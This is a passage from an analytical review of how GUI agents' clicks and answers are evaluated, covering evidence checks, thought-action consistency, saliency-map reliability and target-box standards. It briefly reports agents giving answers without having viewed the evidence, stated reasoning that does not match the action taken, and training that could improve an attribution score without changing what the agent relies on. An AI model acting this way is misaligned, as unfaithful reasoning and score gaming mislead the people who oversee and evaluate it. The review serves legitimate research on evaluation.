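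The gaps have different causes. On the Korean tasks, Claude lost 32 points because it answered without seeing the required evidence, and another 12 because its claims went beyond the evidence. Gemini lost about 11 points for answering without the required evidence and 25 for claims that went beyond it. The tasks in the two languages use different websites, so the table doesn't show how much harder Korean is for the agents.

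The gap between TSR and GSR also varied with the type of task. For the three commercial agents on Korean tasks, it averaged 21 points when the agent mainly had to match the user's words to a site's labels, 41 when it had to work out unstated needs, and 47 when the evidence was visual, such as a badge or a product photo. The English results follow a similar pattern but are less certain because there were only 21 to 27 tasks of each type.

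The judge's labels matched human labels on 91.27% of 126 sampled runs, and most of the disagreements were about evidence in visual tasks. Three people also reviewed 27 Gemini answers that the judge had marked as successful but lacking the required evidence. All three agreed that evidence was missing in 25 of them.

Someone who judges agents by results could object that a correct answer counts even if the agent never looked it up. Nam and colleagues reply that their tasks concern details such as current prices and availability, which an agent cannot know without looking.

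EVIDENT evaluates evidence gathered over a whole task, not the region behind one click. An agent could reach the right page by clicking where the links usually are and still get the full score for its answer. The ESR also shows only that the evidence for the answer was on a screen the agent visited, so the agent may have ignored it and answered from what it learned in training.

### Using the thought to explain a miss

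For single clicks, researchers mainly use the agent's stated reasoning to tell whether it chose the wrong element or chose the right one and missed. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* uses an AI judge to sort failures into four main types, and a task can have more than one. In a cognitive failure, the agent pursues the wrong goal or step. In a visual misunderstanding, it misreads the screen. In hidden operation blindness, it fails to find a command that is out of sight, for example in a menu. In a grounding error, described earlier, it names the correct target in its reasoning but misses it.

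Separating cognitive failures from grounding errors helped to explain a mixed result. The researchers gave GPT-5.4-mini screenshots from similar past tasks as memory and tested it on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. Success rose slightly, from 18.3% to 20.4%. Cognitive failures fell from 82.6% to 75.0%, but grounding errors rose from 27.5% to 36.1%. The screenshots seem to have helped the agent decide what to do while making its clicks less accurate. The researchers then stored small crops around the relevant controls and narrowed the search for useful memories. Grounding errors fell to 22.5% and success rose to 27.2%.

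The label "grounding error" does not identify the cause of a wrong click. In one example, the agent needed to click an icon at the right edge of the screen to add a slide transition. With crops as memory, it clicked (1888, 438) and succeeded. With full screenshots, it clicked (1614, 489), almost 280 pixels away. In both cases, a comment in the agent's code described the target as the Slide Transition icon on the right.

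A 280-pixel miss is hard to explain as a small aiming error. The comment also comes after the coordinates, so if the model writes its answer in order, the comment can't have guided the click. It may only restate what the agent was trying to do.

The same problem would arise on the invented profile page. After the swap, the position-memory agent clicks Like. Someone who saw only where it clicked would think it had confused the two buttons, while someone who also read its thought, "Tap the Follow button", would think it had chosen the right button but missed. Both would overlook the actual cause, which is the agent's habit of clicking where it remembers the button being.

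### How often thought and action disagree

Dong and colleagues measured disagreement between thought and action in six agents, using three datasets of recorded Android tasks, AITZ, CAGUI and AndroidControl. They first checked whether the agent's action matched the reference action. Then an evaluator model read the agent's thought and predicted the action it implied, and they compared this prediction with the reference too.

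A step falls into the execution gap if the thought implies the right action but the agent does something else. It falls into the reasoning gap if the action is right but the thought implies a different one. The table lists the execution gap first, then the reasoning gap, as percentages of all steps.

| Agent | AITZ | CAGUI | AndroidControl |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 3.51 / 9.38 | 2.28 / 8.13 | 8.68 / 3.41 |
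| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | 7.73 / 9.44 | 9.08 / 2.57 | 9.18 / 2.45 |
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 8.48 / 10.57 | 10.35 / 2.44 | 9.15 / 2.85 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 11.85 / 4.69 | 15.32 / 2.06 | 5.53 / 5.41 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 10.29 / 5.12 | 21.75 / 2.88 | 12.31 / 4.74 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 12.19 / 5.76 | 18.29 / 2.64 | 10.43 / 6.18 |

Together, the two gaps account for between 10% and 25% of steps. The execution gap is larger in 14 of the 18 cases, so these agents more often wrote a good thought and acted badly than the reverse. Dong and colleagues attribute the exceptions to shortcuts learned in fine-tuning, which let an agent act correctly whatever it has written.

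These figures are rough, because the evaluator's error rate is about as large as the gaps. It agreed with human annotators on 77% to 94% of the sampled thoughts, even after the researchers dropped unclear cases and cases where the annotators disagreed. For AgentCPM-GUI on AITZ, the evaluator misjudged 23% of the sampled thoughts, while the two gaps add up to 13% of steps.

The evaluator, AgentCPM-GUI-8B, is also one of the agents under test, and it sees the screenshot as well as the thought. If a thought is vague, the evaluator may fill in the missing details from its own training. The largest execution gaps appear on the Chinese apps in CAGUI, where the evaluator is especially good and gets 91% of its own actions right. Part of the apparent gap between thought and action could therefore reflect a difference in skill between the evaluator and the agent being tested.

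Some disagreements are also trivial. In Dong and colleagues' example of a reasoning gap, the agent in a news app writes that it will click the back button in the top left corner, then presses the phone's back key, which is the reference action. The step counts as a mismatch, although the agent went back as it said it would, using a different button.

Larger models seem to do better. Dong and colleagues report that both gaps shrink as UI-TARS grows from 2 to 72 billion parameters, though the largest model's execution gap on AndroidControl is still above 10%. But in the table, the 7-billion-parameter versions have an execution gap of about 9% on the same tasks, so the two sets of results are inconsistent. Neither set separates clicks from other actions, which make up between 28% and 46% of the steps.

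*PACT* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used fixed rules to check whether an agent's actions matched its stated plans. An agent trained with reinforcement learning to produce correct actions followed its plan on 83.71% of the AndroidControl steps that the rules could judge. In one case, it planned to tap a plus button on the screen but launched an app instead.

Hu and colleagues simply reward consistency, but Cai and colleagues object that an agent can also become more consistent by changing a good plan to justify a bad action. Their training method, PACT, uses the reference action to decide whether to correct the plan or the action. If the plan matches the reference and the action doesn't, PACT protects the words of the plan from the penalty for the failed step. It also trains the model to prefer the right action after the same thought.

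With PACT, consistency rose to 89.74%. The agent completed 80 of 116 phone tasks in AndroidWorld, up from 70, and 163 of 369 desktop tasks in OSWorld, up from 151.

A simpler version of the method corrected wrong actions without checking the plan. With this version, the agent's score on the mobile part of ScreenSpot-v2 rose from 91.82% to 96.01%, but its consistency on AndroidControl fell from 83.71% to 80.04%. Training can therefore make an agent better at clicking while making its stated reasoning a worse guide to what it will do.

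### A good thought beside a habitual click

All these checks work best on failures. On the original profile page, the position-memory agent writes "Tap the Follow button" and clicks the Follow button. Hu and colleagues' rule would count the step as consistent, Dong and colleagues' method would count both the thought and the action as right, and a judge that labels failures would have nothing to label. Once the buttons swap places, Dong and colleagues' method would register an execution gap, but the error would already show in the click success rate.

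Such a thought may only echo the instruction, so a more specific one would be easier to test. If the agent wrote "Tap the Follow button, to the right of Like", that description would be false after the swap, which would show that the agent had not read the page properly. But an accurate description wouldn't show that the agent used it to choose the coordinates. For instance, the green background that nearly tripled GLM-4.1V-9B's clicks barely changed how often its reasoning mentioned the item.

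An evaluator can test whether a click depends on the thought by changing the thought and keeping the screen the same. For example, the evaluator replaces "Tap the Follow button" with "Tap the Like button" and lets the agent finish its answer. If the click stays on Follow, the coordinates didn't come from the thought.

In a related test, Cai and colleagues gave two versions of their agent the same thought about tapping a plus button. The ordinary version launched the app, while the version trained with PACT tapped the button. Such a test requires a model that can continue from a thought someone else wrote, which a commercial service may not allow.

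Even if the click follows the new thought, the agent may have found the Like button by remembering its usual position. To check this, the evaluator would also have to swap the buttons and see whether the agent clicks the word "Like" or the place where it used to be.

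## Whether a heat map shows what the click depends on

A person can compare an agent's thought with the screen but can't check a heat map just by looking at it. A map that highlights the Follow button looks right to anyone who knows the agent should click Follow, even if the click didn't depend on the button. Most objections to heat maps come from earlier work on image and text classifiers, and they apply to clicks with some changes.

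### Maps that hardly depend on the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change when those weights are replaced. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed the same even when the whole network was random. Maps from two other methods still showed the outline of a bird, although the signs of their values no longer matched the original map.

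A second test used networks trained on shuffled labels, which a network can memorise but can't use to classify new images. Some methods still gave plausible maps for these networks. The least sensitive maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies these tests to object detectors, which output a location as GUI agents do. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results depend on the images used. On images built with several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation also passed. Results on photographs may therefore not hold for screenshots.

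EAGLE has some protection against this problem because it ranks regions by the model's output probabilities. But its regions follow the edges of buttons and its colours always span the full range, so even a nearly random ranking would produce a tidy picture that could mislead. A quick check would be to run EAGLE on a copy of the agent with random weights. That copy's pass rate in the pointing game would show how often an attribution lands on the target by luck.

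### Damage or missing evidence

Hiding part of a screenshot removes information, but it also creates an image unlike any in the agent's training data. When EAGLE scores a single region out of 50, the insight score comes from a screen that is about 98% blank. A low score might mean that the region holds little evidence, or that the agent handles mostly blank screens poorly.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. Their image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% on normal photographs to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with an average colour. New networks that they trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the images was therefore still there, and the first network's drop in accuracy came largely from the unfamiliar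 input.

"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". In every training and test image, the test removes the pixels that a heat-map method ranks highest. It then trains new networks on the altered images and measures how much accuracy falls. Most of the basic methods tested did no better than a random ranking.

Retraining tests something slightly different, though, as their own artificial example shows. Each data point had 16 features, but only four carried information about the label. Removing the other 12 quickly reduced accuracy without retraining, whereas with retraining, accuracy held until the four informative features began to disappear. Hooker and colleagues conclude that the test without retraining wrongly gives a bad ranking a good score.

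But all 16 features in their formula share a noise term, and a least-squares model can use the 12 uninformative features to estimate that noise and subtract it, so the original model does depend on them. ROAR shows where useful information is. Hiding features without retraining shows what a particular model needs, though the result also includes the effects of damaging the input. For a click, what the particular model needs matters more. If someone removed the Follow button from every training screen, a new agent could learn to find the spot from the layout, but that wouldn't show whether the old agent read the label.

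ROAR would also take a great deal of compute with an agent of 8 billion parameters, since the benchmark needed five networks for each of 540 altered datasets. It may favour smooth maps too. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that smoothing alone brought one method's result level with the best. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that ROAR and a related test called ROAD are persistently biased towards blurry maps.

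The best reply to the objection about damage is that current models may tolerate missing regions better than the networks of 2018. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues studied errors caused by how researchers remove parts of an image. In one of their examples, reproduced in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a classifier labelled a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle after random parts were blanked out. A small vision transformer kept its original answer or gave a reasonable one for the parts still visible. GUI agents generally use transformers too, but the example doesn't show that they behave normally on a screen that is 98% blank.

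A gentler way to hide regions is to blur them. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes a protocol for vision-language models that replaces regions with blurred copies in up to 20 steps. On a screenshot, blurring may make the word "Follow" unreadable but leave the shape, colour and position of every button. An agent that relies on layout would then keep clicking the same spot, and the test would understate that reliance.

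Another option is to hide only a small part of the image. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) limits its tests to 10%, 20% and 30% of the image, to measure the effect before large masks dominate. This works for deletion, which leaves at least 70% of the image, but it helps much less with insertion, because a screen with 10% of its content restored is still 90% blank.

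On a web page, an evaluator can avoid most of the damage by editing the page's code to make the Follow button invisible while keeping its space. The browser then draws an otherwise normal page. Suppose the probability of the original click falls from 0.90 to 0.35 when a black patch covers the button, but only to 0.80 when the button is invisible. Most of the first drop would then be due to the patch. The evaluator could also test a similar patch over an empty part of the page for comparison.

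### Clues in the supplied answer

Teacher forcing creates a different problem because, when EAGLE scores the coordinates, the agent has already received its original thought ("Tap the Follow button") and any earlier digits.

Suppose the agent writes [800, 170] one digit at a time. Once the evaluator supplies the 8, the first coordinate must be between 800 and 899, and all of those values fall within the width of the Follow button. The coordinate's other two digits can't move the click off the button horizontally, but EAGLE gives them the same weight as the 8.

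A long thought can also outweigh the click. Suppose the earlier agent, which reads the label for its thought but chooses its coordinates out of habit, gives an answer with 20 thought tokens and six coordinate tokens. The scores are invented. The first two rows show the average EAGLE score per token, and the last two show totals.

| Part of the answer | Follow button | Rest of the layout |
|---|---|---|
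| Thought, per token | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Coordinates, per token | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Whole answer, total | 28.8 | 27.2 |
| Coordinates alone, total | 4.8 | 7.2 |

Attribution for the whole answer ranks the button first, so it passes the pointing game, but attribution for the coordinates alone ranks the layout first. The whole-answer map mainly explains why the agent wrote a particular sentence.

Chen, Sun and colleagues chose to explain the whole answer because they wanted the evidence for the thought and the evidence for the action to agree. The failure described earlier, in which the agent returned a status message instead of clicking, shows the drawback. After training with their method, the agent's map highlighted the correct follow button, but the agent still didn't click, so the map can't have explained a click.

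One argument for teacher forcing is that an evaluator needs a fixed answer to compare probabilities across altered screens. *Tracing the Evidence* also keeps the generated tokens fixed, on the grounds that they are the reasoning to be explained. With EAGLE, the evaluator can choose which tokens to score. When Chen, Guo and colleagues scored only the image-sensitive tokens in answers to questions about photographs, EAGLE's lead over LLaVA-CAM on the insertion test grew from 0.03 to 0.09. These results are for one model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, but they show how much the choice of tokens can matter.

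Scoring the coordinates alone can also miss part of what the click depends on. Given the instruction "Keep me up to date with this person", an agent may have to read the page before it decides to tap Follow. If the evaluator supplies the thought that the agent should tap Follow, the map leaves out whatever the agent used to reach that decision.

An evaluator could compare three rankings of the screen regions: one for the whole answer, one for the coordinates with the thought supplied, and one for the coordinates without it. The third is possible because AgentCPM-GUI's answer format makes the thought optional, though the agent may act differently without one. If the same region comes first in all three rankings, teacher forcing probably didn't affect the result much. If Follow comes first only for the whole answer, the evaluator shouldn't treat the map as an explanation of the click.

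### Regions larger than the button

When the invented profile page is divided into 50 regions, the average region is two and a half times the size of the Follow button. A common measure of overlap divides the area two shapes share by the total area they cover. If an average region contains the whole button, the overlap is 16,000 / 40,000 = 0.4, so the region would count as off-target under a threshold of 0.5.

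The same problem can arise on real screens. In the Android record described earlier, the browser icon's box is 152 pixels on each side and covers 23,104 pixels. The recorded click must lie inside the box, so the screen must be between about 1,195 and 1,452 pixels wide and between 2,665 and 2,831 pixels tall. An average region would cover roughly 64,000 to 82,000 pixels of that screen. Even if it contained the whole icon, the overlap would be 0.28 to 0.36.

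This matters for training as well as evaluation. Chen, Sun and colleagues penalise an agent when its top region overlaps the target by less than a threshold, but they don't give the threshold's value. If it was 0.5, their method would often have penalised agents for using the region that contained the target. They also mention coverage as a possible measure. If coverage means the share of the target inside the region, the Follow example scores 1.0, but so does any region that contains the whole target, even one covering half the screen.

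The pointing game needs no threshold but has a similar ambiguity. Every pixel in an EAGLE region has the same value, so about 40,000 pixels tie for the strongest point. A program that picks one of them at random would hit the Follow button 40% of the time, even when the region contains the whole button. A program that accepts any overlap would pass a region that barely touches the button.

Supporters can reply that an evaluator could fix this by using smaller regions, but that would be slow. EAGLE took about 436 seconds per caption with 64 regions on Qwen2.5-VL 7B. With 200 regions, it would need nearly ten times as many evaluations and take about 70 minutes at the same speed.

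Dividing only the top-ranked region into smaller pieces and ranking those takes less computation. For a web page, the evaluator could also divide the screenshot along the boundaries of interface elements, so that the Follow button becomes its own region. If an attribution fails with 50 regions but passes with element-shaped ones, the original failure probably came from how the screenshot was divided rather than from the agent.

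### Tests that repeat the search

A short formula shows how closely EAGLE's search matches the insertion and deletion tests. With N regions and n output tokens, let I be the average probability on the insertion curve and D the average on the deletion curve. If both tests hide regions in the same way and take one step per region, then:

total of EAGLE's scores along the ranking = N × n × (1 + I − D)

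For the label-reading agent, EAGLE's scores were 1.25, 1.55, 1.75 and 1.85, which add up to 6.40. The insertion average is 0.775 and the deletion average is 0.175, so the formula gives the same total, 4 × 1 × (1 + 0.775 − 0.175) = 6.40. Ranking regions by this total therefore gives the same order as ranking them by the insertion average minus the deletion average.

The published results fit this pattern. For captions by Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the gap between insertion and deletion scores is 0.241 for EAGLE, 0.053 for IGOS++ and 0.014 for LLaVA-CAM. Each half of the search objective, used alone, also does almost as well as the full method on its matching test.

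Optimising directly for a quantity the user cares about is reasonable. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* describes the aim as finding a compact set of visual evidence that survives behavioural testing without too many model runs. EAGLE is a sensible way to find which regions preserve an answer under masking. Its high scores show that the search works, but not that masking reveals what the agent uses on a normal screen.

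A more independent test would use one kind of change to choose the regions and another to judge them. An evaluator could rank regions by covering them with black patches, then remove the top-ranked element from the page's code and have the agent answer again. Chen, Guo and colleagues did something similar with hallucinated objects, judging success by the model's new answer instead of the probability of its old one. But they still hid the regions with masks, so their test doesn't address the objection about damage.

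### When methods disagree

Chen, Sun and colleagues provide a clear example of disagreement. They tested three image classifiers on photographs with outlined objects, using three attribution methods. RISE shows the model many randomly masked copies of an image and gives more weight to the pixels that tend to be visible when the score is high. The gradient method was Grad-ECLIP for the two transformers, CLIP and ViT, and Grad-CAM for ResNet-101, an older type of network. LIMA searches for regions in much the same way as EAGLE.

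The table shows the percentage of images that pass the pointing game, averaged over three training runs. The first number is for ordinary fine-tuning and the second is for training with a penalty on off-target evidence.

| Classifier | RISE | Gradient method | LIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 24.0 / 25.3 | 33.5 / 32.9 | 45.7 / 47.3 |
| ViT | 38.0 / 42.0 | 34.0 / 35.6 | 49.3 / 50.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 40.3 / 46.0 | 37.9 / 48.9 | 45.3 / 56.0 |

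For the ordinary CLIP classifier, LIMA's pass rate is almost twice that of RISE, so the pass-or-fail result must differ between the two methods on at least 21.7% of the images, and probably on more. The choice of method can also change which classifier looks better. ViT scores 14 points higher than CLIP with RISE, but the two are almost equal with the gradient method.

Vision-language models show the same problem. On captions by LLaVA-1.5 7B, EAGLE's strongest point fell inside the named object's box 80.5% of the time, and TAM's did 18.2% of the time. A developer using only TAM might conclude that the model rarely relies on the objects it names, while one using EAGLE would conclude that it usually does. TAM did much better on newer models, and Chen, Guo and colleagues attribute its poor result on LLaVA-1.5 to TAM's reliance on that model's internal activations.

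Some disagreement between methods is legitimate because they measure different things. A gradient estimates the effect of a very small change, while EAGLE and LIMA measure the effect of removing whole regions. Making a Follow button slightly paler might not affect an agent at all, even if the agent couldn't find its target without the button. An evaluator should decide which kind of change matters before choosing a method.

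Researchers had a similar dispute over attention. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compared attention weights with gradients in models that classified or answered questions about text. The average rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, was about 0.37 on film reviews and only about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. For a simpler model that processed each word separately, the average was at least 0.48 on every dataset, so the weak agreement depended partly on the model's design.

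"Attention is not Explanation" also reports a search for different attention weights that would give the same prediction. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste". Another set emphasised "was" and produced essentially the same output, so the two maps can't both show which word the prediction depended on.

In a reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that this experiment separated the attention weights from the network that computes them, so the trained model might never produce the alternative weights. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) suggests using saliency methods instead, but those have the problems already described.

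How well an attention heat map explains a GUI agent's click depends on how the model uses attention to choose where to click. In GUI-Actor without its verifier, the attention weights determine which patch the agent clicks. In a model that writes its coordinates as text, much of the computation happens after any one attention map, and the same click may be compatible with very different maps.

Mathematical guarantees don't ensure that a heat map shows what the click depends on, either. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods with two attractive properties, completeness and linearity. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on baseline inputs. A method is linear if it gives each feature the value it would have alone whenever features contribute separately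 to the output. The widely used methods SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

A model f with one input x shows the difficulty. Completeness requires the attribution to equal f(x) minus the average of f over the baseline values. Suppose those values are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and we want to explain the output at x = 0. The functions f(x) = x, f(x) = −x and f(x) = 0 all get an attribution of zero, even though increasing x raises the first output, lowers the second and leaves the third unchanged.

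Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen with any sufficiently flexible class of models, including ordinary neural networks. For any two kinds of behaviour near an input, the class contains a model of each kind that receives the same attribution. A user who sees only the attribution can't be sure of identifying the model's behaviour better than by guessing. In their experiments on images, all five methods, including simple gradients, did about as well as random guessing. But they treated each pixel as a separate feature, so this result may not apply to whole buttons.

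The theorem doesn't cover EAGLE, because EAGLE's scores don't add up in the way completeness requires. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives another reason not to dismiss methods that score regions together. It proves that attributing importance to single features can fail even for very simple functions when the features are correlated, but it gives a positive result for groups of features.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the question precisely and then querying the model many times. For example, to find out whether a medical classifier uses a watermark on an X-ray, an evaluator would vary the watermark and watch the output. EAGLE also queries the model many times, but mostly on screens with missing pieces. If two methods give conflicting results for the Follow button, moving the button and changing the layout separately would show which method gave the better prediction.

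### Training on the score

An attribution is harder to trust once a model has been trained to improve it. Chen, Sun and colleagues used EAGLE both to decide when to penalise their GUI agent and to evaluate it. The pass rate in the pointing game rose from 81.5% to 86.2%, but the agent might have changed how it responds to EAGLE's altered screens without changing how it uses normal ones.

The penalty makes this possible because it acts on masked copies of the screenshot. When the top-scoring region is off-target, training lowers that region's score. One way to lower it is to make the agent less certain of its answer when it sees only that region on an otherwise blank screen. The agent could still click out of a position habit on complete screens. The other half of the score is more promising, because it rewards the agent for staying confident when only the off-target region is hidden.

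Training used only LIMA, so the classifiers' results with RISE and a gradient method provide an independent check. In the table, the pass rate with these two methods rose in five of six comparisons and fell by 0.7 points in the other, CLIP with the gradient method. Gains weren't consistently larger with LIMA. For ViT, the pass rate rose by 1.0 point with LIMA and 4.0 points with RISE, which would be surprising if training had only taught the model to pass when tested with LIMA.

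The evidence is strongest for ResNet-101, whose pass rate rose by 5.7 points with RISE and 11.0 with Grad-CAM. Some of the other gains are small compared with the variation between runs. For example, CLIP's pass rate with RISE rose by 1.3 points, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.6. Two older training methods did slightly better than this one on ViT when judged by RISE, so the check supports training on spatial evidence more than this method of doing it.

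Chen, Sun and colleagues report no such check for the GUI agent. LLaVA-CAM, TAM or a version of RISE could provide one if adapted to this model. Testing the attribution method on an agent before using it in training would also help. *Saliency-R1* (2026), which trains a vision-language model with a reward based on its heat maps, tests its mapping method by insertion and deletion on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. On captions, its deletion score was 5.46% lower than the next best method's with 5% of pixels removed, and 2.57% lower with 30% removed. But good results before training wouldn't guarantee that the maps stayed reliable afterwards.

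### Planting a known cue

Researchers usually don't know what a model relied on, so they can't tell whether its heat map is right. They can avoid this problem by training a model to rely on a cue they have chosen. The small grey squares that Ross and colleagues added to handwritten digits were one such cue. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* uses a related design, with a shape and a digit in each image. The researchers trained one model to name the shape and another to name the digit. Each model's maps highlighted the object it was trained to name and differed from those of an untrained model.

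Neither EAGLE paper includes a planted cue, but a version for GUI agents could work as follows:

1. Train two copies of the same agent on screens with an orange dot. For the first copy, the instruction is always "Tap the correct button", and the dot is 300 pixels above the target. For the second, the instruction names the button, and the dot appears at random.
2. Move the dot on new screens. The first agent's clicks should move with it, while the second agent's should stay on the named button. This confirms what each agent relies on.
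3. Produce maps for both agents on screens where the dot is back in its usual place, and count how often the top region contains it.

With 50 regions, a random ranking would put the dot's region first on about 2% of screens. A useful method should rank it first on most screens for the first agent and rarely for the second. The second agent is essential because a method that just highlights bright objects would rank the dot's region first for both.

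An evaluator could use the same two agents to help resolve most of the earlier disputes. They could compare black patches with blurred ones, whole answers with coordinates alone, and large regions with small ones, then see which choices identify the dot most reliably. They could compare attribution methods in the same way.

It could also show whether training an agent on a score changes only the score. The evaluator would penalise the first agent for relying on the dot until the dot disappeared from its heat maps, then move the dot again. If the clicks still followed the dot, training would have changed the heat maps without removing the agent's reliance on the dot.

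A method that detects a planted orange dot might still miss the cues agents pick up in ordinary training. Those cues may be faint or spread over several elements, so the evaluator should also plant smaller and less obvious ones. Small marks also test whether the regions are small enough. A dot 40 pixels wide would cover about 3% of an average region, so EAGLE might not separate it from its surroundings.

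Position memory is harder to test because a position isn't a visible object. Suppose an agent's probability of clicking (800, 340) is 0.90 whatever the screen shows. Every region would get an insight score of 0.90 and a necessity score of 0.10, so all the totals would be 1.00. EAGLE would still rank one region first, and that region might contain the Follow button. The correct result is that no region matters. An evaluator could confirm this by hiding the whole screen and checking that the probability of the click stays at 0.90.

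## Whether the target's box is the right standard of evidence

Even if a heat map shows exactly what a click depends on, an evaluator still has to decide what a good agent should depend on. The pointing game uses the target box as the standard, which marks where a click should land. But an agent often has to look elsewhere to find out which element to click.

### Evidence that belongs outside the box

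A checkbox is usually a small square that looks like every other checkbox on the page. The text beside it explains what ticking it does, but a bounding box drawn tightly around the square leaves that text out.

Web standards treat such text as part of what identifies a control. W3C's *Accessible Name and Description Computation 1.2* (2026), a working draft, describes how a browser determines the name a screen reader speaks for each control. If the page's code links the control to other elements, the browser joins their text to form the name. Otherwise it looks for a name or label supplied in the code. If there is none, it uses text inside the control.

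Instructions that name a landmark, such as "the button above Email" and the relational instructions Wang and colleagues tested, also require the agent to use evidence outside the target's box.

The state of the application can matter too. *HATS* (2026), which describes a way to produce training examples for GUI agents, uses the term "context dependency" for similar elements that do different things in different settings. A "+" button might create a folder on one screen and add a contact on another, even though the pixels inside its box could be identical.

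An open dialog can also change what a button does, or disable it. *GUI-AIMA* shows a failure in Microsoft Word in which the model, instead of using the open "Paragraph" window, clicked a button elsewhere that had the same function but wasn't clickable. *MMBench-GUI* (2025), a benchmark covering several platforms, lists telling active controls from greyed-out ones as an open problem. An agent may have to compare a pale button with its neighbours to tell whether it is disabled.

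### Two identical Delete buttons

Suppose a screen of 1,000 by 2,000 pixels lists two files. The first row has "Budget.pdf" on the left and a Delete button at [700, 400, 900, 480]. The second row has "Photos.zip" and an identical button at [700, 560, 900, 640]. The instruction is "Delete Budget.pdf".

An agent that looks only at the buttons can't tell which file each one deletes. If the named file is equally likely to be in either row, always choosing the upper button or picking one at random is right half the time, and no other rule based on the buttons alone does better. To choose correctly more often, the agent has to read the file names.

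The table gives invented EAGLE scores for an agent that reads the row and for one that always clicks the upper Delete button. Both agents give the correct click a probability of 0.90 on the full screen.

| Region | Row-reading agent: alone / hidden | Score | Button-only agent: alone / hidden | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Budget.pdf" | 0.55 / 0.40 | 1.15 | 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Upper Delete button (target) | 0.50 / 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.70 / 0.20 | 1.50 |
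| "Photos.zip" | 0.15 / 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Lower Delete button | 0.10 / 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.20 |

The row-reading agent fails the pointing game because its top region is the file name, while the button-only agent passes. If the two files then swap places, the row-reading agent correctly clicks the lower button, but the button-only agent deletes the wrong file.

A test in Firefox's source code, available on Searchfox, uses the same layout, with a Delete button beside each file in a list. The test checks that the browser names each button from its own label and the file's link, so one button is named "Delete Documentation.pdf". A screen reader would therefore read out the file name, which a strict pointing game counts as off-target.

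Agents do badly when nothing tells them which row to use. On the Gitea site in *Right Click, Wrong Box*, the three models got about a third of the instructions right when several matching elements did different things, compared with 88% to 90% when there was only one match. But the instructions gave only the element's type and text, so even an agent that read every row couldn't have known which copy to click. A fair test of whether agents read the rows would need instructions that specify the row.

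### Using the box in training

A poor standard does more damage when it is used as a training penalty. The method of Chen, Sun and colleagues lowers the score of the top region if it is off-target, and also penalises any increase in the score from later off-target regions.

The penalty would therefore apply to the row-reading agent whether the file name ranked first or second. The ordinary training loss still favours the correct click, so the agent might keep reading file names where it needs them, but the penalty discourages this.

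For comparison, Chen, Sun and colleagues trained an agent without an attribution penalty. On about half of the training examples, they blurred or blanked out everything beyond a slightly enlarged target box. In the file list, this would leave only one readable Delete button, which the agent could find without knowing which file it belonged to. The pass rate in the pointing game rose from 81.5% to 84.6%, so training that removes legitimate context can improve the score.

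Chen, Sun and colleagues acknowledge these limits, calling their boxes "weak, potentially incomplete guidance rather than causal ground truth". They warn that a box can leave out legitimate context or reflect an annotator's assumptions, and that a mistaken penalty may suppress valid evidence. They also note a risk for users whose languages, visual conventions or accessibility settings differ from those in the training data.

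All 936 of Chen, Sun and colleagues' tasks are in Chinese. In an Arabic interface, a checkbox's label usually sits on the opposite side, and enlarged text can push a label onto a different line from its control. An agent trained to discount text outside the target's box could struggle with these layouts, where it may most need that text. The team leaves tests on such interfaces to future work.

### When the target is off the screen

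If the target is off screen, there is no box to compare with the heat map. The evidence for scrolling may include a row of items cut off at the screen's edge. It also includes the fact that the target isn't visible anywhere, which a heat map can't highlight because it has no location on the screen.

In October 2026, *Chart the Invisible* reported how seven agents, including GPT-5.4, choose between swiping and clicking. The researchers collected 218 interactions from 55 Android apps. The right next step was a swipe in 192 of them and a click on a visible target in the other 26.

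On average, the agents chose correctly in 90.1% of the cases that needed a click and 42.9% of those that needed a swipe. In 83.7% of the failed swipe cases, or 47.8% of all swipe cases, they clicked a visible but wrong element.

Agents succeeded in 36.8% of cases when 25% to 75% of the target was visible, compared with 47.2% when less than 25% was. Some of these failures may be harmless, because tapping the visible half of a button often works. Swipe direction made a larger difference, with success rates of 57.4% for vertical swipes and 25.3% for horizontal ones. The researchers connect this to the convention that lists scroll vertically.

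They then tried showing agents where they could scroll, using their model Hagasu to draw boxes around the scrollable regions of a screenshot. Across nine models, the share of necessary swipes that the agents recognised rose from 46.0% to 53.9%. Boxes drawn by people gave 52.6%, so better boxes alone seem unlikely to solve the problem. An agent also has to work out that its target isn't already on the screen.

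Incomplete boxes can mislead an agent. In a travel app, Hagasu marked a row that scrolled sideways but missed the scrollable page around it. The agent kept swiping the row and gave up, although scrolling down the page would have revealed a "View more" link. Evaluators who use scrollable regions as the standard of evidence could also miss one.

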